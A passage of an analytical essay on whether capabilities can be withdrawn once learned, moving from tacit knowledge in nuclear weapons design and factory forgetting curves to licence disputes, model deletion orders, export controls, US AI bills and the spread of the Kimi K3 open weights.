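MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the conventional wisdom that nobody can "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, from tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person through practice. Widely stored explicit knowledge will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge can die out if nobody new learns it. They argued that if nuclear weapons design rests partly on tacit knowledge, and everyone stopped designing and producing the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the surviving diagrams and instructions would not be enough. People could build the bomb again, but they would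 in a sense have to reinvent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi took no position on whether such a pause was likely or desirable.

The evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb well enough to set it out in five introductory lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that once there was enough plutonium the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the difficulty was practical. The staff had to learn to mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, to find crucibles that molten plutonium would not attack, and to set off the explosive at every point of a sphere at almost the same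 instant.

The paper also draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the time of the interviews, the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but did not trust them on their own. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield counted as "pretty good". The designers also relied on judgement acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests.

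Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb also needed years of work, even when they had a design or people who had helped build one. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium weapon, but the Soviet team still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years to reproduce it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took five years, longer than the original project took. The British could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then needed several years to master implosion.

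Although the research was not meant to show this, it explains why recalling experts can hurt a licensee even when the documents stay behind. The experts take with them whatever they have not yet taught.

The case for uninvention has weak points, and MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of them. Everyone now knows that the bomb is possible and roughly which routes work, so a new programme would avoid the doubts and dead ends of the first. Some of the skills survive in other trades. People who run nuclear power plants learn to handle and machine nuclear materials, and the mining and armaments industries use shaped explosive charges. Computers and machine tools now on sale can do what Los Alamos had to do by hand. A group content with a crude weapon might also need much less skill than any state programme has used.

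The historical comparison is also flawed. Every country after the United States had to make its plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so the length of its programme does not show how hard the design was. The interviews could be biased too, because designers who want to keep testing have a motive to say that computers are not enough. According to the paper, however, people at the laboratories who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

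Iraq is a useful test of the point about machine tools. Before the 1991 Gulf War it bought vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras, and it collected the published literature thoroughly. After about fifteen years it still had no bomb. Part of the delay was due to an Israeli air raid in 1981, which destroyed its most promising source of plutonium. But inspectors also found a shortage of skilled people, and a core design so close to going off by accident that one of them said he would not want to be near it if it fell off a desk.

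An experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is evidence against the view that design depends heavily on apprenticeship. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus, the aim was to find out whether a few capable newcomers could produce a credible design. They succeeded. The result weakens the wider argument less, because the three men never had to cast an explosive lens or machine plutonium, the steps where the British and Soviet teams had struggled.

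Ritchie (2023) offers a more modest version of the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of that system breaks down. The loss of tacit knowledge contributes to this, as do new forms of governance. This seems more defensible than expecting the skill to vanish by itself.

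Uninvention is hard for a licensor to bring about, though, because it needs the cooperation of the people who have the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi were imagining states that had chosen to stop, but Bulgaria's rifle makers carried on after their licence ended, and workers who make rifles every week do not forget how. A licensor could try to force a stoppage by withholding an essential part, then wait for the workforce to disperse and lose its skill. Whether this is realistic depends on how long that would take.

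### Measuring how fast experience fades

Economists have estimated this for shipyards and aircraft factories. In the older theory of the learning curve, a factory's experience is the total number of units it has ever made. Each doubling of that total cuts the labour needed for the next unit by a fixed percentage, traditionally about 20 per cent for aircraft. Experience is never lost in this theory, so an aircraft built twenty years ago counts as much as one built last month.

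Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in a 1990 study of American shipyards in the Second World War. They let experience wear away:

K(t) = d × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the experience a factory has at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it made the month before, and d is the share of its experience it keeps from one month to the next. If d is 1, nothing fades and the formula gives the old running total. Suppose d is 0.96 and a factory has experience worth 100 aircraft. If it builds nothing for a month, its experience drops to 96, and if it builds two aircraft, to 98. It has to build four a month to stay at 100.

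If a factory makes q units a month and keeps a fraction d of its experience from one month to the next, its experience levels off at q divided by (1 − d). When d is 0.96, that is 25 months' worth of production, however long the factory has been open. When d is 0.75, it is four months' worth, so a factory with a long history would have hardly any advantage over one that had been busy for several months.

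To estimate d, researchers need a factory whose output goes up and down. Benkard explains in *Learning and Forgetting* that military production is usually too steady, so slow learning with no forgetting looks much the same as faster learning with some forgetting. The Lockheed L-1011, an American airliner, was far more suitable. Lockheed built 250 of them from 1970 to 1984, at a rate that varied between 4 and 42 a year, and gave Benkard the labour hours for each one.

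The hours needed to build each aircraft fell as the learning curve predicts until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had needed. After that, they rose. A running total of aircraft built cannot explain the rise, because it never goes down. Benkard tested other explanations, including a 1977 strike, changes in the rate of production and the price of materials, but none accounted for it. Adding one parameter to the model to let experience fade cut the total squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. The estimate of d, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, was about 0.96, which leaves 61 per cent after a year.

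Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the airliner, the L-1011-500, around the time the hours were rising. Benkard allowed for this by letting experience with one version count only partly towards the other, and found that about 70 per cent of the production tasks overlapped. Without that allowance, the model had attributed some of the extra work on the new version to forgetting, and so underestimated d.

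The data don't show whether individual workers lost their skills or left their jobs. Workers may have lost skills because a single assembly could take up to four weeks and some tasks came up rarely. Lockheed's union agreement also let senior workers move into vacancies and displace junior ones during layoffs, so one job opening could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A firm with a more stable workforce might keep more than 96 per cent.

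Estimates of how quickly the wartime shipyards lost knowledge differ widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards lost between 15 and 25 per cent of their experience every month, according to a passage by the researcher César Hidalgo quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At the faster rate, which matches the usually cited monthly retention of 0.75, only 3 per cent remains after a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the US National Archives, allowed for changes in the kinds of ship the yards were building, and found much lower rates of forgetting, which he concluded "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's result as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is right only for the top of that range.

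| Estimate | What the factory made | Kept each month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Wartime ships | 75 to 85% | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports it | Wartime ships | 94 to 97% | 48 to 69% |
| Thompson, lowest rate of forgetting | Wartime ships | 100% | 100% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 96% | 61% |

Thompson's correction and Benkard's allowance for the L-1011-500 address the same problem. If a yard switches to a more difficult ship, its hours go up, and the increase will look like forgetting in a model that doesn't account for the switch. This probably affects the estimate of 0.75, so it would be unwise to base an argument on it. Benkard's figure is better supported, but it comes from one product at one company with unusual rules about who did which job.

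All these studies measure labour hours. They show how efficiently a factory works, and say little about whether it can make the product at all. In Benkard's model, doubling a factory's experience cuts the labour for each aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent. It follows that a factory that stopped for a year and dropped to 61 per cent of its experience would need something like 35 to 45 per cent more labour for its next aircraft. After five years the same arithmetic gives between four and a half and six times the labour, which is close to starting again. (This stretches the model well beyond its data, because Lockheed never stopped for anything like that long. The formula also has no lower limit, so over a long enough pause it would make the aircraft infinitely expensive, even for a company that had kept all its drawings and tools.)

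Even on that pessimistic estimate, the factory could build the aircraft again about as well as it built the first one. The formula applies to people at work, while drawings and model weights last as long as the paper or disk that holds them. To benefit from decay, a licensor would have to keep the whole line idle for years. During that time, no other supplier could step in, as the Soviet Union did when it supplied India with heavy water, and the licensee's engineers could not learn to make the missing part themselves.

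## What contracts, courts and governments can order

A licensor that cannot wait decades for its licensee's skills to fade can go to court or ask its government for help. Depending on the contract and the country, it can demand that a former licensee stop using the know-how, return or destroy documents, keep what it has learned secret, and ask permission before exporting. These demands are directed at a particular person or company, and they work if somebody can find that party, check whether it is complying, and penalize disobedience.

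Exports are the easiest to check, because a fighter aircraft in a foreign air force is hard to hide. Checking whether a factory is still using a secret process is much harder.

### Duties that outlast the licence

The United States requires its companies to include some of these duties in every agreement that lets a foreign firm manufacture American-designed weapons. Under sections 124.8 and 124.9 of the State Department's arms export rules, every provision that refers to the department or the US government must stay binding after the agreement ends.

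Several duties survive in this way. The licensee needs the department's approval to pass the technical data, or anything made from it, to another foreign person, unless the agreement or an exemption already allows it. It also needs approval to sell the weapon outside the agreed territory. Even inside that territory, it may sell only to governments and to private firms buying under a government contract. One of the parties must report each year how many weapons the licensee sold, for how much and to whom.

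Under an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), the American company also had to warn the government at least 30 days before an agreement expired, and the agreement had to describe as precisely as possible the know-how it would transfer. This description could help in a later dispute about what the licensee had learned from the licensor and what it had worked out for itself.

Neither 124.8 nor 124.9 requires the licensee to stop manufacturing or return the drawings. The American company can negotiate those terms, but the government's standard clauses deal mainly with where the weapons and data go next.

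A licensor's country can control a licensee's exports when the licensee still needs that country. In 1977 the United States blocked Israel's sale of 24 Kfir fighters to Ecuador. Israel built the aircraft, but the engine was an American design, so the sale needed American consent. Israel depended on the United States for both engines and military aid. Ecuador got its Kfirs only after a later administration approved a smaller sale. Bulgaria, which needed much less from Russia, refused to let Moscow decide where it exported its rifles.

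Countries have disagreed about whether a licensor should be able to forbid all use of the licensed technology after the licence term ends. European competition law has generally allowed it. The European Commission accepted such a ban in a 1996 regulation, as long as the know-how was still secret or the patents were still in force, and took much the same view in its 2014 guidelines. A licensor that could not stop a former licensee from competing with it might refuse to license at all.

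Governments of countries that imported technology often thought that a company that had paid for a technology for years and trained its own staff to use it should end up owning the ability. China's 1985 rules on technology imports reflected this view. Without special approval, a contract could not run for more than ten years or forbid the Chinese recipient from using the technology after the contract expired. Rules that took effect in 2002 instead let the two sides negotiate over continued use.

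Brazil reached a similar result through its patent office, INPI, which registers technology contracts. INPI long held that a foreign company could sell unpatented know-how to a Brazilian one but not lend it, and it rejected clauses that required the recipient to stop using the know-how when the contract ended. It dropped this position around the end of 2022. Under the older rules, a factory that kept using the know-how after its contract expired could be in breach in Germany but within its rights in China or Brazil.

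Even where European law allows a licensor to ban the use of its know-how, the ban depends on the know-how staying secret. If the know-how becomes public through no fault of the licensee, the licensor has little left to protect, since competitors who never signed an agreement may use it freely. A developer gives up this kind of protection when it publishes its model's weights.

### Arm and Nuvia

A recent dispute over computer chips tested a licensor's power to demand destruction. The British company Arm owns the instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) used in nearly all smartphones. Nuvia, a Californian start-up, had a licence to design its own processors around it. In 2021 the chipmaker Qualcomm bought Nuvia for about $1.4 billion. Arm said Nuvia could not pass its licence to a new owner without Arm's consent, and ended the licence in 2022.

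Arm (2022) sued that August and asked the court to enforce a contractual obligation to destroy certain Nuvia designs. This went well beyond asking for its own documents back, because Nuvia's engineers had done most of the work on these processors. Gerard Williams, a Nuvia founder, later testified that Arm's technology made up one per cent or less of the finished designs.

Qualcomm had its own licence from Arm and argued that it covered the Nuvia work too. In December 2024 a Delaware jury largely agreed, finding that the processors were properly licensed. It reached a verdict on two of three counts but deadlocked on whether Nuvia itself had broken its agreement (The Star, *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute*, 2025). On 30 September 2025 Judge Maryellen Noreika dismissed that count as well and refused Arm a new trial (Sbeglia Nin, *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm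 vs. Arm case*, 2025). Arm said it would appeal immediately.

The judge's reasoning matters more for other licensors than the jury's verdict, because few former licensees have a second licence to rely on. She found that Arm had failed to prove that Nuvia's alleged breach harmed it. *Qualcomm Wins Decisive Post-Trial Victory in High-Profile Licensing Dispute Against Arm*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes her citing testimony from Arm's chief executive that the company had earned record licensing and royalty revenue after ending Nuvia's licence. The firm represented the winning side, but the quotation is from the ruling. A licensor that has lost no money and wants a design destroyed because it is dangerous might find it even harder to prove harm to itself.

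The case also took three years to reach judgment. Laptops with processors descended from Nuvia's designs went on sale in June 2024, six months before the trial. Arm tried to increase the pressure that October by giving notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's own licence, but had withdrawn it by February 2025.

### Westinghouse and South Korea's reactors

Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, got much more from a former licensee, although it did not win in court either. South Korea had learned to build large reactors under a 1987 agreement with another American firm, Combustion Engineering, whose nuclear business Westinghouse acquired in 2000. Korean engineers developed the design into a reactor called the APR1400. They also replaced the last items they had relied on Westinghouse for, including the main coolant pumps and the design software. The state company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power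 (KHNP) then offered the reactor abroad as Korean technology.

Westinghouse argued that the APR1400 still contained its intellectual property. It also relied on Part 810, US Department of Energy rules that can require a company to get permission before transferring American nuclear technology to another country. In October 2022 it sued KHNP and its parent company in Washington, asking the court to declare that these rules covered Korean exports to Poland, the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia. The court dismissed the case in September 2023 because only the US government could enforce the rules. It did not decide who owned the technology.

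When KHNP tried to notify the Department of Energy about its Czech bid, the department returned the papers because an American company had to submit them. In practice, KHNP needed the cooperation of Westinghouse, the competitor that was suing it. The Czech government chose KHNP in July 2024 to build two reactors at Dukovany. Westinghouse challenged that choice too, while arbitration over the intellectual property continued.

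The companies settled in January 2025 and kept the terms confidential. In August, South Korean media reported that KHNP and its parent had agreed to buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse, and pay it about $175 million in licence fees, for each reactor they export over the next 50 years. They had also reportedly agreed to leave most of Europe and North America to Westinghouse, except for the Czech project at Dukovany. If the payments apply to that project, they come to $1.65 billion for its two reactors, about 9 per cent of a contract worth roughly $18.6 billion.

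None of this took away South Korea's ability to build reactors, and KHNP kept building them at home throughout. Westinghouse's leverage came from the export market, where a buyer spending billions on a plant that will run for 60 years does not want a lawsuit over it. South Korea also relies on the United States as an ally and nuclear supplier. Russia had neither advantage against the rifle factories, whose customers could buy and take delivery within months.

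### Termination clauses in model licences

Unlike Arm and Westinghouse, a developer that publishes weights usually does not know whom to sue, and many licences in use would give it no grounds to sue even if it did.

The licence for Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025, allows Meta to end the agreement if the user breaks its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models, from the same year, are similar and extend the duty to models the user has derived from Gemma. Other developers use standard software licences written long before anyone published a large AI model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence.

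| Licence | When the developer can end it | What the holder must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | If the user breaks the terms | Delete the model and stop using it |
| Gemma 3 | If the user breaks the terms | Delete the model and its derivatives and stop using them |
| Apache 2.0 | The copyright licence is irrevocable; the patent licence ends if the user brings certain patent suits | No duty to delete |
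| MIT | No termination clause | No duty to delete |

Meta and Google can end a licence only when the user has done something wrong, but a recall would have to reach every user. If Meta discovered that Llama 4 was dangerous, it could not use its termination clause to make a law-abiding hospital delete its copy. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT has more or less promised not to take it back, since people chose these licences for software partly so that nobody could take it away later.

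The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, reserved a right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if the user broke the terms. But a downloaded model can run without any connection to the developer, so reserving that right does not by itself provide a way to exercise it.

Developers also cannot identify everyone who holds a copy of their model. Meta asks people to give their details and accept the licence before they download Llama from its official pages. But it also allows them to pass the model on with a copy of the licence, so Meta's list of downloaders soon stops matching the actual holders. Someone who gets the file from a friend or an anonymous upload may never have agreed to the licence, and a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it.

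The developer would need a right against such a person that does not depend on agreement. Trade secret law is no help after publication. Copyright might help, but it is unsettled whether it covers weights. American copyright law protects work by human authors, and although people choose a model's data and design, an automated process sets the weights. Even if a court ruled in the developer's favour, enforcing the ruling would require finding the disk that holds the copy.

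### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy models because of how the companies made them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about when it applied facial recognition to their photographs and had broken its promise to delete the pictures of users who closed their accounts.

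The settlement also required Everalbum to delete, within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Deleting only the photographs would have let the company keep what it had gained from them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer must give up illegal profits.

This comes closer to removing a learned ability than anything a licensor can do to a rifle factory. A company can erase a model, whereas engineers cannot forget what they know on command. If the company has also lost the training data, it cannot simply train the same model again. Its staff still have their experience, however, and could build a similar model from data they obtained properly.

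In 2023 the FTC also tried to reach copies held by third parties. Its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, required the company to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. That works when the company knows who the third parties are. A developer of an open-weight model could fully comply with a deletion order by erasing every copy on its own servers, while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

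American copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for such an order, covering models trained on its articles. In the largest settlement over AI training, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but the agreement did not require it to destroy any model.

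### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission does not need to show that the developer obtained its data wrongly before making these requests.

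A provider that ignores a "request" under the article risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Act's duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 93, took effect a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet these duties.

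The Act is less clear about what recalling a model would involve. It defines recall only for AI *systems*, and Article 93 applies the word to models without defining it again. The provider of a hosted model could comply by cutting off European customers. The provider of an open-weight model could arrange takedowns and warn the users it knows about. That might well satisfy the Commission, since the provider has no way to retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, but those copies would remain in their hands.

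The Commission's request also goes to the provider, not to everyone who has the file. Somebody who modifies a model heavily enough may become the provider of a new one, and the Commission could then approach them separately. It cannot make the request to someone who only runs the original at home.

### Why export controls miss published weights

US export controls can still apply to an item after it moves from one country to another, so a person who never signed a contract with the manufacturer may need a US licence to send it on. In principle, this would solve the problem of the unknown holder.

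In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control, 4E091, specifically for model weights. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered only the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and did not apply to weights that the developer had published. Under the rule, "published" means roughly that the public can get the material without restrictions on passing it on, so a model's licence terms could affect whether its weights qualified.

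The government never enforced the rule that contained this control. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exemption for published weights still matters because any replacement rule would face the same difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain the worldwide spread of weights after publication.

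In 2013 the State Department tried to recall a different kind of file. That May, a Texas group called Defense Distributed put plans for a 3D-printed pistol on the internet. Within days the department told the group to take them down, because publishing them might count as exporting weapons data without permission. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times, and the order did not remove the copies on file-sharing sites.

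The First Amendment may also limit what the US government can order. In the 1990s the government used export rules to stop people from publishing encryption software, and two federal appeals courts held that source code could count as protected speech. Weights differ from source code in that programmers do not write or read them directly. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

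The lawyer Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can stop something on its way to many users. An order can be strong while the developer still has the only copies, as when the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 to restrict access to two Anthropic models. After publication, the remaining points of control are the computers that run the model, the companies that store or host it, and the businesses that develop new versions.

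The Commerce Department is now trying to control the computers more tightly. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that will remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The bureau says the rule is meant to cover running advanced models as well as training them, so it could limit what a Chinese company does with weights it already has. It is much less useful against a small model that fits on a personal computer, or against somebody who bought the chips years ago.

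Governments could also target the websites and cloud companies that people use to get and run models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for banning open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. People download weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He cites the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop law-abiding Americans while bad actors abroad could still download the file. He replies that governments ban guns and pirated films even though the bans don't stop everyone, and that driving a model underground would deter ordinary companies and users.

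MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies. A bank will not build its customer service on a banned model. But he goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to use a hosting platform or a cloud company, because people can also share files directly and run models on their own machines. This matters less for large models, since someone who needs $200,000 worth of processors has fewer ways of avoiding the cloud than someone who needs a laptop. MacCarthy sees offshore computers and companies as the real gap in enforcement, and proposes cooperation with China to close it.

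The US government can also restrict dealings with particular companies. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions too, which could cover open-weight models. Either measure might mean fewer new models, but it would not remove the Chinese models that American companies had already downloaded.

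Control over a model is strongest before publication, but US policy was weakest at that stage in 2026. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The review therefore covered hosted models, which their developers could switch off later, but not the models that nobody could take back.

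### What the US bills would let the government block

Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, much as an American arms company needs approval before it licenses a foreign factory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

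The SAFE AI Act also includes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues note that this power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Any weights published during that period would already be public when the evaluators began work.

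The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors have revised it since the summer, but the July version in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) details how an emergency order could work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, so the power applies before and after release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

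A first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would then last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who disobeyed deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

The July text deals with copying more directly than any of the production licences discussed so far. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would extend to modified versions of the model, and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs after the order took effect. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. Meta could not release a modified version of a banned Llama model under another name, but someone who had already downloaded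 the original and was working independently of Meta could apparently go on modifying it.

Another bill, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and turn it off completely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. No developer could guarantee this kind of shutdown for weights it had already published. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, so it might not apply to a company that gives its model away and earns little from it.

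## Taking down published model weights

How much a takedown achieves depends on how far the file has already travelled, and a popular model travels quickly.

A good recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 17 July 2026 and at first offered only through its own services. On 27 July it published the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models. In Moonshot's own tests, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot has shown no sign of wanting to recall the model, but K3's first weeks make it fairly easy to see what a recall could have reached.

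### From upload to download

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Downloading them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes just over three hours.

The published files are a little larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes, which would take about three and a half hours on the same line. (K3's number format stores scaling factors alongside the four-bit values, and some parts of the model probably use more than four bits.)

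Before the upload, Moonshot could still change its mind, although others already had copies of the weights. In *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, the American hosting company Baseten thanks Moonshot for early access to them. Moonshot knew who the early recipients were and could have asked each of them to delete the file.

That changed with the release on 27 July. The Chinese business reporter 李 (2026) writes in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download the model half an hour beforehand. Within 30 minutes of the release, K3 had more than 4,000 likes, which Hugging Face's chief executive called the fastest growth of any release on the site. Neither number is a count of copies, since people can like a model without downloading it, or the reverse.

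At this stage the developer can delete the model's page, and so can the site that hosts it. Deletion stops anyone who has not finished downloading the model. It also affects people whose software fetches the model from its original address each time they set up a new machine. Anyone who has already saved the complete file can still use it.

Some developers release model weights without a central download page. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a US government report on open weights, gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no single website to send a takedown request to.

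The same chapter quotes a contrary comment from the code-sharing site GitHub, which argued that "the default state is obscurity" even for material that anyone can access, and that wide availability depends on sites that help people find it. If so, a takedown can greatly reduce how many people get a model even if copies remain, because most people won't search for a file that has disappeared from the usual place. GitHub was arguing against government restrictions at the time, but its point seems right for a model that few people had noticed, though K3 was never such a model.

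### Mirrors and compressed copies

A mirror is a complete copy of a file at another address. The K3 licence, on the model's Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*), lets anyone copy, distribute and even sell the weights, as long as the copyright and permission notices stay attached. Moonshot would therefore have trouble arguing that an ordinary mirror infringed its rights. A site could still remove a mirror if Moonshot asked or a government ordered it to.

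Compression makes the copies harder to find. Other people quickly published smaller versions of K3 by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, offers 594-gigabyte and 861-gigabyte versions. It calls them 1-bit and 2-bit, though their sizes work out to about 1.7 and 2.5 bits per parameter on average. Unsloth reports "top-1 accuracy" of roughly 79 and 90 per cent, which is presumably how often the smaller model's most likely next piece of text matches the original's.

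A website can automatically block exact copies of a file by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Compression changes the hash, so a site that wanted to remove every version of K3 would also have to search names and descriptions, which uploaders can change.

AtomicBot published its own compressed versions of K3, though it admits that most people won't be able to run them. It made them partly as "an archival base", so that they would already exist when better hardware or software arrived. A recall of K3 would have to get copies deleted by people who had saved them on purpose, as well as by people who had forgotten to delete them.

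### Models built on the original

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further so that it behaves differently or does a particular job better. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes tools for fine-tuning K3 that were ready on the day of its release. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and whoever does this can share the modified model.

A fine-tuned model may have a different name and owner from the original. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. After reports that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, Moonshot confirmed this and congratulated Cursor in a statement quoted in *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot added that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised partnership.

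In that case Moonshot could at least have contacted Fireworks and Cursor. But Composer 2's users may not have known they were using a Moonshot model, so they might not have realized that a public warning about K2.5 applied to them. Someone who fine-tunes the weights on private machines doesn't have to tell anybody, so the developer may never learn that the new model exists.

### Companies that sell access

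By the evening of 27 July, Willison had found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to companies that run the models. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba announced on release day that K3 ran on their own hardware, and Google Cloud published instructions for its customers.

Several of these companies had prepared in advance, but preparation was not essential. The hosting company Umans reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it had no agreement with Moonshot and no advance briefing. It started from the public download and had K3 running for customers by the end of the day, relying heavily on open-source software for running the model that was released the same day.

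Moonshot had good reason to welcome other companies running K3. Three days after announcing the model, it had stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes use of computing capacity that other companies have already built. A takedown would therefore have deprived Moonshot of much of its own distribution.

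Moonshot keeps some influence over the larger hosts. Under the K3 licence, a business that sells access to language models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That agreement could let Moonshot tell the host to stop serving the model. But smaller hosts and companies that use K3 only internally don't need an agreement, and the standard licence has no termination clause. Moonshot also runs a test that checks whether a host's version of the model behaves properly, which Baseten found useful. The test gives Moonshot a reason to talk to hosts, but Moonshot can't use it to make them stop serving K3.

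### Why large hosts matter more for large models

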